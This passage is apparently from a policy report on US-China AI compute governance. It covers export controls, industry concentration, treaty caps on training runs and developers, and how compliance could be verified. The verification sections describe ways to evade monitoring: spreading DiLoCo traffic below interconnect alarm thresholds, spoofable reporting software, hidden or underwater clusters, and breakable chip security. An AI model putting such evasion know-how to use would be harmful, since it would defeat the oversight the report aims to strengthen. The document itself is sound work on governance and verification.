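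A quieter response, restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, could matter more for dispersal. China's commerce ministry had discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu months before the rule, according to a Reuters report relayed in China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*. American companies have come to rely on Chinese models, whose share of the text those companies processed on OpenRouter rose from 11.5% at the start of 2026 to 45% in early July. If Beijing closed its models, small American developers would lose some of the best free starting points for building their own. A US ban on Chinese open models, which some in Washington want, would have the same effect.

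The rule may also leave each government knowing less about the other. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Washington could see some of what Chinese companies were doing while they rented from clouds that use American chips. Smuggled chips and Chinese-made ones are harder to observe. Losing this information makes another false alarm like the missile gap more likely, and it would make a secret Chinese merger harder to detect. The loss isn't always harmful, though, because in the models of technology races, better information sometimes makes a close contest more dangerous.

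### Do the controls favour the largest American companies?

The exclusion for American companies helps them against foreign competitors. A Singaporean start-up needs a licence to buy even a hundred advanced chips for use at home, while Amazon can ship tens of thousands to Singapore as long as its supplier files reports. The Diffusion Rule would have let each small foreign buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, under a simpler procedure, according to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. BIS has since removed the whole rule, including that exception.

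But the exclusion depends on where a company has its headquarters, not its size, so a small American cloud company qualifies just as Microsoft does. The Diffusion Rule did more for the giants, because companies with data centres in many countries had the most to gain from it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how the rule offered American and allied companies a single authorisation for data centres around the world.

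Compliance costs favour large companies. If checking customers and applying for licences costs a cloud company $5 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a company that earns $100 million and 0.005% for one that earns $100 billion. The real difference would be smaller, because costs rise with the number of customers, but every company needs some lawyers and records. Lenders and investors also have to look at a data centre's customers, and they may prefer companies with an established compliance department.

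Nobody seems to have measured how much this has concentrated the American industry. The effect on frontier developers is probably small, because most of their data centres are in the United States, where the rule requires no export licence. The five hyperscalers also owned most of the world's AI compute before the rule existed, because they had spent far more than anyone else.

Chip design may suffer more, because factories can make advanced chips freely only for designers that BIS has approved or authorised. Companies based outside a group of allied countries and Taiwan can't obtain authorised status, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel as a country whose designers face immediate disruption. If young chip companies there lose orders, developers will have fewer alternatives to Nvidia, which would hurt the smallest developers most because they have the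 least bargaining power.

The capacity that Chinese companies give up could have the opposite effect. Tencent had reportedly arranged to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, but Oracle called off the deal in early November after American officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk. If enforcement is strict, up to 1.2 million H100-equivalents could eventually come onto the rental market. Smaller developers could rent some of this capacity and train larger models than they can now. If OpenAI and Anthropic outbid them, the controls would strengthen the two developers that already lead in the United States.

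## What would an international compute agreement have to limit?

Unlike export controls, which hold back one country without its consent, a compute agreement would bind both the United States and China. It might therefore let the United States disperse its AI industry without first getting far ahead of China. But an agreement could cap each training run, each developer's compute or each country's total compute, and these caps would have very different effects on a rival that concentrates its compute.

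### Three caps compared

Suppose countries A and B each hold 100 units of compute. A has divided its units equally among five developers, while B keeps all 100 in one national project. Any organisation can put all its compute into a single training run.

| Limit in both countries | Largest run in A | Largest run in B | Where B is still ahead of each developer in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 | Runs, experiments and AI agents |
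| National cap of 50 | 10 | 50 | Runs, experiments and AI agents |
| Per-run cap of 20 | 20 | 20 | Experiments and AI agents |
| Per-developer cap of 20 | 20 | 20 | Nowhere, if B's developers are independent |

With no agreement, B's largest run is five times the size of A's. A national cap of 50 halves both countries' compute but leaves the ratio at five, so A has as much reason as before to merge its developers.

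A national cap could even make the gap look worse. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer makes up a fivefold difference in about 7 months. If the cap stops compute from growing and only a threefold yearly improvement in training methods remains, catching up takes ln(5) / ln(3) years, or about 18 months. B also advances more slowly under the cap, so each month of its lead represents less progress, but a nervous government might consider only the number of months.

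Unequal national caps would suit A better. If B could hold only 20 units, each of A's developers would match B. Countries have accepted unequal limits before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan about three tons of battleships for every five it allowed the United States, but in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

A per-run cap of 20 makes the largest training runs in A and B the same size. It doesn't restrict A, since none of its developers could have trained anything larger. But B can still carry out five such runs at once and keep the best model, test five times as many ideas as any developer in A, and run five times as many AI agents.

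That advantage could grow. Suppose again that research speed rises with the square root of the number of agents, and that B's methods become three times as efficient each year. A developer with a fifth as many agents would make its methods only 1.6 times as efficient each year. After two years, B would get 3.4 times as much out of a 20-unit run as A's developers would, and after a little over two and a half years its advantage would be fivefold again. As before, A's developers could prevent this by sharing their discoveries.

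A per-developer cap of 20 forces B to divide its compute among at least five organisations. B then loses its advantage because it is as dispersed as A. In the two-state game, the cap reduces both the gain from concentrating and the loss from facing a concentrated rival.

It also demands the most of B, which has to reorganise its whole industry. And B could cheat without hiding any chips, by setting up five companies that share all their results and take orders from the same ministry. The treaty would therefore have to define an independent developer, and that definition would be hard to agree on when a government already owns part of some developers.

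### What the main proposals would limit

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that fears AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which might take decades. The draft sets three thresholds:

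- Above 10^22 FLOP, a training run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, the draft bans post-training, which here includes any further training of models that existed before the treaty.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, it bans all training runs, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

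Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used nearly six times as much compute as the highest threshold. People could keep running models like it, but nobody could train another at that scale. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or one network would have to keep them in a declared facility, though private companies could still own them.

The draft caps the compute used in each run but not the total a developer or a country may hold, so B could keep its 100 units in one project. The coalition's governing council could limit the number of AI chips made each year, to stop a country from building up the capacity for a sudden dash to superintelligence. That would slow the growth of compute without changing how any country divides it.

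Other writers have proposed very different thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, reports one of the lowest, 10^21 FLOP, from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the highest threshold it lists for a ban is 10^27 FLOP, a million times higher.

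The level of a per-run cap determines how many developers in a country can each have enough compute for the largest legal run. The table assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 100 days, and that the United States has about 14 million H100-equivalents.

| Ban above | Proposed by | H100-equivalents for the largest legal run | American developers that could each carry one out |
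|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 290 | 50,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 5,000 |
| 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Bilge | 7,200 | 2,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre | 290,000 | 50 |

Even the loosest of these bans would leave room for ten times as many American frontier developers as there are now. Under any of them, dispersing the industry would put a country at almost no disadvantage in the size of its training runs. But a low cap also means that most of a country's chips can be used only to run models and experiments, where a rival with a concentrated industry still has the advantage.

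Scholefield and colleagues propose a less strict treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Crossing its threshold would trigger oversight, but not an automatic ban. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and risk management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. In the example, B could pass its audits and then do a 100-unit run. The treaty would help A's developers keep up only if the institutes found B's larger runs too dangerous. They might not be able to tell, since current tests can't certify a system as safe, as the British institute acknowledges.

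*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits of AI with poorer countries, and coordinate to deny chips and cloud computing to countries that don't join. The plan sets no numerical cap on compute. It would reduce B's total compute if B stayed out, as a wider set of export controls would. If B joined and met the safety standards, it could buy chips and pool as many as it liked.

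O'Keefe thinks the plan would work best if private companies did most frontier development. Governments might be lenient towards their national champions, but they would find it even harder to regulate their own AI projects. So the plan is least effective at limiting a national project, the kind of rival that makes dispersal risky.

Belfield proposes two bodies modelled on nuclear institutions. An International AI Agency would promote access to AI and monitor safety, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. A Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if they followed the agency's rules. The agreement would begin with a registry giving each advanced chip a unique identity number, and later add random audits. Belfield considers chips easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, because many steps in the chip supply chain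 depend on one to three companies, whereas each item covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

These bodies would decide who may have advanced chips, but they wouldn't stop a compliant country from putting all its chips in one project. They could still be useful to a country that wanted its rival's AI industry to disperse, because a registry of chips and their owners would provide much of what is needed to enforce a cap on each developer's compute.

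### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that their efficiency triples each year, which matches the rate assumed so far. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve in one year what takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP today, and in three years what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today.

To keep the same models out of reach, the cap would have to fall just as fast, to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. After a little over four years it would reach 10^22, the size below which MIRI's draft requires no approval. Sixteen H100s can complete a run of that size in about a week. The draft lets people keep sixteen H100s without monitoring partly because the chips would currently need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

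Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A treaty body would have little warning of another jump like that.

If A and B both learn better methods, the balance between them stays the same, but the cap becomes less safe for everyone. The risk is greater in a dispersed industry, where more developers could build something dangerous with a legal run. If B keeps its discoveries secret, however, it can pull ahead of A while every run it declares stays within the limit.

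Most treaty proposals therefore provide for changes to the threshold. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil want member states to review it at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler favour changes as often as every couple of months. MIRI's draft holds a review conference every three years, and in that time the same training run could become equivalent to one 27 times as large. The draft's technical body can act sooner. In an emergency, its director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it.

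That council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can block a decision. Scher and colleagues see this veto as protection against pressure to relax the limits. But the cap has to keep falling, so a country with better methods than its rival could weaken it by refusing to agree to a reduction. A treaty could avoid this by lowering the cap automatically each year unless both countries agreed to keep it unchanged.

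Belfield's plan moves its threshold in the opposite direction. Governments would start by scrutinising runs above 10^26 FLOP and raise that figure over time, so that the rules covered only the few largest runs. This keeps the burden on small developers low, but the models that escape scrutiny keep improving, because the compute limit rises and methods get better.

### Limits on research and on running models

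MIRI's draft tries to slow the erosion by restricting the research that causes it. The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. The coalition's technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

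If the restrictions cut progress from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, it would be 11 years instead of four before a run of 10^22 FLOP could match a present run of 10^24. The restrictions would also make the per-run cap much more useful to a dispersed country, because B's extra compute would give it little advantage in experiments if most of those experiments were illegal.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". Restricting it would also take away one of the few ways a small developer can compete with a large one. Some of DeepSeek's clever engineering, for example, would probably count as restricted research. A research ban would also be much harder to check than a cap on training runs, because a small group working on a different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers.

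AI agents complicate this further because they can do research too. If they can do most of the research, limits on human researchers won't be enough. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on MIRI's draft, would let people keep running existing models on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues similarly judged that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to greatly advance the creation of superintelligence. That judgement looks less secure now that METR has estimated how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work.

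Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe or largely automate AI research, a treaty must control inference as well as training. *The Closing Window* notes that inspectors would then have to monitor even small clusters that could run such a model. This is a strong argument for agreeing on limits early, because rules on training are less intrusive than rules on what every AI system is doing.

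An inference limit could apply to a country, an organisation or a data centre. A national limit would leave B's project with five times as many agents as each developer in A, just as a national cap on all compute would. A limit on the processing speed available to each organisation would help A more. *How to Catch a GPU* lists Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. If this ceiling covered everything an organisation controls, it would be a strict per-developer cap, since OpenAI was using about 17 times that much in December 2025. If it covered each data centre separately, a developer could get round it by using several.

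### One project shared by rival countries

Some proposals would end the national race by having countries develop the most advanced AI together. Under the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), only one international laboratory could train models above a threshold, which Miotti and Wasil put at 10^24 FLOP. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban even that laboratory from going above 2.5 × 10^25. Miles Brundage has outlined a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, whose members share equipment that few of them could afford alone.

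Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose merging a top laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. They think arms control is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on something better, whereas one that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth. But copying a model costs almost nothing, so both countries can have the best one. A promise to share models would not be credible, since either side could keep its best model secret. The two governments would therefore fund one laboratory, adapt its model separately for each country, and split the compute for running it roughly equally.

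This works only while the joint laboratory has the best models in the world. Goldstein and Salib rely on money and talented staff to keep it ahead, while MAGIC relies on a ban on large training runs elsewhere. Without a ban, a secret national project could overtake the laboratory and restart the race.

Suppose A and B each give half their compute to a joint laboratory. The laboratory then has 100 units, each of A's developers has 10, and B's national project has 50. As long as the laboratory stays ahead and gives both countries access, A no longer needs to fear that B will have better models, which removes its foreign reason to concentrate compute. But the laboratory is itself a larger concentration, with ten times as much compute as any developer in A and twice as much as B's national project.

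Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that if AI quickly improved itself after reaching human level, the first project to get there might become a world government in practice, because nobody else could resist it. If several governments controlled the project, the risk of dictatorship would be lower, since the others could oppose one that became authoritarian. Forethought also proposes making this arrangement temporary, with the governments renegotiating it after a fixed number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did.

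Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to global democratic control, partly because global control might increase the risk of authoritarianism. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a coalition. A coalition without China would leave the rivalry with China in place. Forethought would therefore give outsiders major benefits and credible assurances that the coalition's project would not violate their sovereignty, but it is hard to see what assurance would satisfy a government facing a possible world government in which it had no vote.

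### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a way to restrain rivals that doesn't depend on agreed caps. If one great power seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI, others could sabotage its project, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking its data centres. Each power would expect this and so hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

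If the threat worked, B could keep its 100 units together but could not safely use them to seek total dominance. A might then tolerate having weaker developers. But A would be very unlikely to attack B's data centres to stop B from getting a few months ahead in cyberweapons or taking A's export markets, so A would still face the ordinary disadvantages of dispersal.

According to Goldstein and Salib, experts strongly disagree about whether a country could disable a rival's AI by force without starting a full-scale war. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These precedents are not reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do. If Rendall and colleagues are right that neither would attack over harmless-looking research,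 racing is less likely to cause a war, but the threat of sabotage is also less likely to deter it.

The two sides would also need to have the same understanding of what would provoke an attack. A treaty can set a numerical limit such as 10^24 FLOP, but states would have to use judgement to decide whether a rival was attempting to gain dominance. A project that was improving its methods on chips it already had might show few outward signs of how close it was to dominance.

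States can also combine agreements with sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI publication, discusses how to make a regime of threatened sabotage more stable, and considers agreements as part of it. MIRI's draft treaty lets members use cyberattacks or military force as a last resort against anyone trying to build superintelligence, normally after trying sanctions and other pressure. The attacker would have to explain its aims publicly and stop once the danger was over.

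### Would caps protect today's leaders?

A cap on new training runs would not remove existing models. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, OpenAI could go on selling GPT-5, which took about 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If training efficiency kept improving at its usual rate of threefold a year, a newcomer would need nearly four years to match GPT-5 within the cap. If limits on research slowed that rate to 1.5-fold, it would need more than ten. Research limits that make a cap last longer therefore also protect the companies that trained large models before it began.

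The leaders would also lose the ability to train larger models. Without a cap, rising costs might shut newcomers out even further. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier run in 2030 could use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP and need a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. By contrast, the 290 H100s needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $9 million at Scher and colleagues' price for 2025. Universities and start-ups could afford to train the largest new models allowed, though these would still be weaker than the best models trained before the cap.

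Open-weight models would narrow the gap. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Anyone could keep running these models and adapt them with up to 10^23 FLOP. A treaty could narrow the gap further by making leading developers license their closed models to competitors.

Countries without frontier developers would have the strongest complaint, since a cap could leave them permanently dependent on foreign models. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe proposes benefit-sharing in response, which could include cheap access to models, computing capacity reserved for running them, help with adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe warns that sharing chips or model weights would be riskier, because a country could keep them and then break the agreement. But a country that receives only access would still depend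 on its supplier, which could withdraw that access at any time.

### Who would control the enforcers?

Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP. Since 16 H100s can do a run of that size in a week, nearly every serious developer would need their permission. The coalition would also approve transfers of AI chips and decide which research was legal. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, then surrender or destroy its large clusters. People who support dispersal because they fear concentrated power have good reason to worry about a body like this.

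Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse some of these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. They say a private company will probably build superintelligence if nobody stops it, and that one to ten people might then control it. The coalition would stop anyone from having that power, and would not run a frontier laboratory itself. This argument is convincing if superintelligence is close and would bring dominance, but if it is decades away, the treaty would create strong powers of surveillance and refusal to prevent something that might not have happened anyway.

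The draft also divides control. The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, and each uses its own intelligence services to check compliance. But this mainly protects the two countries from each other. Other members can suggest amendments but can't vote on them unless they join the council. The council decides by consensus, so it could not formally condemn an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's agreement.

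A government that wanted a national champion could also have its inspectors delay the champion's domestic competitors and cite safety every time. Requiring the government to publish its reasons for each refusal, and letting companies appeal to the courts, would make this harder, though military projects might escape both.

O'Keefe doubts that anyone yet knows how to design an international regulator that states would trust with direct power over their AI companies. Chips for Peace would instead have each state enforce common standards at home, while experts from an international body and other member states checked its enforcement. This centralises less power, but it leaves each government in charge of regulating its own national champion.

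## Could states check that limits are kept?

A country can hardly rely on a compute agreement if it can't tell whether its rival is cheating. It has to find out where the rival's declared chips are, what they are computing, and whether the rival has hidden any others. The three types of cap need different answers:

| Limit | Location of declared chips | What they are computing | Hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
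| National cap | Needed | Not needed | Needed, but small errors matter little |
| Per-developer cap | Needed, along with who controls each chip | Only whose work it is | Needed, but small errors matter little |
| Per-run cap | Needed | Needed in detail | Needed, down to small clusters if the cap is low |

A national cap is the easiest limit to check because it requires only a count. If each country may hold ten million H100-equivalents, a hidden cluster of 100,000 adds just 1% to a cheating country's total.

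Under a per-developer cap, inspectors must also work out who controls each chip. They can't use equipment to determine whether five companies are independent or take orders from the same ministry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), largely leaves aside rules about company ownership, though it suggests that whistleblowers and similar methods could help.

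Inspectors checking a per-run cap need to know what every large group of chips is doing. They also need each model's full history, since a developer could stop a run just below the cap, save the weights and continue training the following week.

### Counting the chips

A registry like the one Belfield proposes would have to record each chip's owner and location. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how inspectors could follow new chips from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Inspectors would have few factories to watch, because few companies make advanced chips or the memory those chips need. Export licences already produce some of the necessary records.

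Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents) to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* guesses that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, nearly as many as Anthropic was using in December 2025.

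The missing chips would matter less to a national cap over time. If chip sales keep growing at the present rate, chips sold after the registry opens will make up 84% of the world's stock within two years. A million missing chips would then be less than 1% of that stock, down from 5%. But better training methods would let their owner do more with them each year, which is a problem for a per-run cap.

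Inspectors would then visit the declared sites. Nuclear inspectors already do something similar, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). States declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, check the layout of buildings and keep the sites under surveillance. For AI, inspectors could examine data centres during construction to rule out hidden rooms, read the identity numbers on a random sample of chips, and use cameras to check that nobody moves the chips.

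Rival powers have accepted intrusive inspections before. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American production in Utah.

States can use satellite images to check some declarations without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of xAI's Colossus in Memphis and a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and found inconsistencies at these sites.

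AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, calls for a new inspectorate modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but AI inspectors would have to revise their methods continually because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

### Checking what the chips compute

States can roughly check a data centre's declared computing against its electricity use. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s declares one training run of 10^24 FLOP. The run should take about three days, so if the chips draw full power for 30 days, the operator has to explain the other 27 days. Baker and colleagues warn that such measurements are imprecise, so this method suits agreements in which a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm.

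Network traffic can help distinguish training from inference. During training, copies of a model work on different data and constantly exchange corrections to its weights. During inference, the copies answer users' questions and need little communication with one another. An agreement could therefore limit the links between groups of chips, so that the chips could serve customers but not train a large model together.

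*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested a proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second on data sent between computers, using four Nvidia A100 chips in two connected computers. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between them, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images peaked at 700 kilobytes per second, still below the limit.

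They then tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method that exchanges corrections far less often. DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected the occasional bursts.

The monitor also raises an alarm when more than 2 gigabytes cross the link in an hour, but a developer using DiLoCo might avoid detection by spreading the traffic evenly to stay below that level. It could send all 100 gigabytes this way in about 50 hours, whereas ordinary training would need about 200 days. The test was very small. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also call their software "trivially spoofable" because the developer controls the computers that report the traffic. They did not test reinforcement learning, which is largely inference and so might escape the limit.

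A network tap would record the contents of the traffic as well as its volume. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for the links between a data centre and the outside world:

1. The tap calculates a hash of each record that enters or leaves. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the record.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the developer keeps the records.
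3. The inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the developer must enter the matching records into a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the computation and reports whether the results match.

If a fraction f of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there are. A developer could still run a secret computation inside the building, but would struggle to get the results out through the monitored links.

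In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a similar check on the training run itself. The chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep enough information about each run to prove how it had produced those weights. An inspector could later retrieve a snapshot and ask for the proof. Inspectors could also repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and compare the results. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer might fake records of work it never did, so inspectors would need further tests to catch forgeries.

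Security hardware could make these records harder to falsify. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small "guarantee processor". This processor could examine all data entering or leaving the chip and send authenticated reports to an inspector. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a run that exceeded a cap. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building such features into new chips and adding them to existing ones.

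The main difficulty is protecting the hardware from its owner, who may have a government's help. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. Flaws built into a chip often can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### What is ready now?

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six "layers". Each layer, if fully developed, could check compliance with an agreement on its own, so a state that used several would have backups.

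| Layer | State of readiness in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to set up | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Usable with little preparation | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Hard for other countries to check |
| Network taps | Needs development | The best versions require redesigned equipment beside the chips |
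| Power meters and other sensors | Needs development | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Security features in chips | Basic versions exist | Probably possible to break |

The layers that depend on people could therefore support an agreement fairly soon, and governments could improve them before any treaty. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends that Congress protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

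It is harder to say when the technical layers will be ready. Baker and colleagues recommend building pilots and having expert attackers test them before manufacturing equipment at scale. Chips with new security features would take years to design and produce, but devices added to existing data centres could be quicker. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version of their network tap in a few months, but proving that it can resist a hostile government is a much bigger task.

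*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for MIRI, sets two design targets for a complete verification system. Governments should be able to install it within weeks or months, and it should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

Some companies are piloting verification methods. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes Amodo's own test, which uses network taps and repeated computations on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing methods on racks of H100s. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and is due to publish the results, including failures. Amodo gives no results for either project.

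This research has had little funding. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on flexible hardware guarantees and a further $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for hardware methods more generally, which together would buy fewer than 500 H100 chips.

### How large would a hidden cluster have to be?

The time a hidden cluster needs to break a per-run cap is the cap divided by the cluster's speed. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. An H100 needs about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so this cluster draws about 1 megawatt (MW).

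| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer would see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | A building with chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A fairly small building with large cooling towers | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
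| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large data centre | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

Satellites are a good way to find the larger clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which image-recognition software identified every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are little help in finding the smallest clusters, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 H100s.

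Limits are harder to check when a state deliberately hides its compute. *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. A state might even put a cluster under water, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds it unclear whether this could work at the scale of frontier training. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have experience building such sites, so hiring one could expose the plan.

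Newer chips also do more work per watt. If they needed 40% less power than H100s for the same work, a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s would draw 6 MW, which is below the size that the satellite test reliably detected.

The amount of hardware a cheater would need therefore depends heavily on the level of the cap. With a single container of chips, a cheater could break MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in under ten months. Breaking a cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year would take about 80,000 H100s and 80 MW of power. That higher cap would still leave room for about 50 American frontier developers.

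But the higher cap would also have to fall as training methods improved. At the usual rate of threefold a year, it would fall to about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP after three years. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed that in three and a half months.

Governments have to decide how much undetected computing they can tolerate. War on the Rocks compares this decision to the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the two sides disagreed about the number of inspections. Their numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty was acceptable, and the resulting treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive checks.

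### How dispersal affects checking

More developers wouldn't necessarily mean more buildings to inspect, because fifty developers could rent from the same few cloud companies that supply five today. Inspectors could concentrate on those companies' sites, but they would need the companies' rental records to apply a per-developer cap. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it.

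If every developer builds its own data centres, inspectors have more sites to visit. Suppose they can make 50 visits a year. If five developers have two sites each, inspectors can visit every site five times a year, but with fifty such developers they can reach only half the sites. A developer cheating at one site would then have at most a 50% chance of a visit there in any year, so the penalty for cheating would have to be larger.

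A dispersed industry may have more potential whistleblowers, but fewer people may know about any one violation. Developers named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. If 300 people know about an illegal run and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^300, or 78%. If only 20 know, the chance is less than 10%.

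A small developer could probably hide a violation more easily than a large one, but a government that secretly directed five supposedly independent companies would need accomplices in all of them. If there were 300 in each, and each person independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting the scheme, the chance of at least one report would be over 99.9%. The 0.5% is invented, and people who work together are unlikely to decide independently. Still, whistleblowers look particularly useful for checking whether developers are independent, which chip counts can't reveal.

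Competitors also have a commercial reason to report one another. But a government can threaten people who speak out. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet staff in person, which would make whistleblowers harder to silence.

In a dispersed industry, a per-run cap is hardest to enforce against small undeclared runs, because so many organisations have enough chips to exceed it. MIRI's draft would require all but the smallest clusters to be in declared facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that moving chips into monitored facilities would let an operator shut down every chip in a building from one place. This would make enforcement easier, but whoever controlled the switches could also stop a developer for political reasons.

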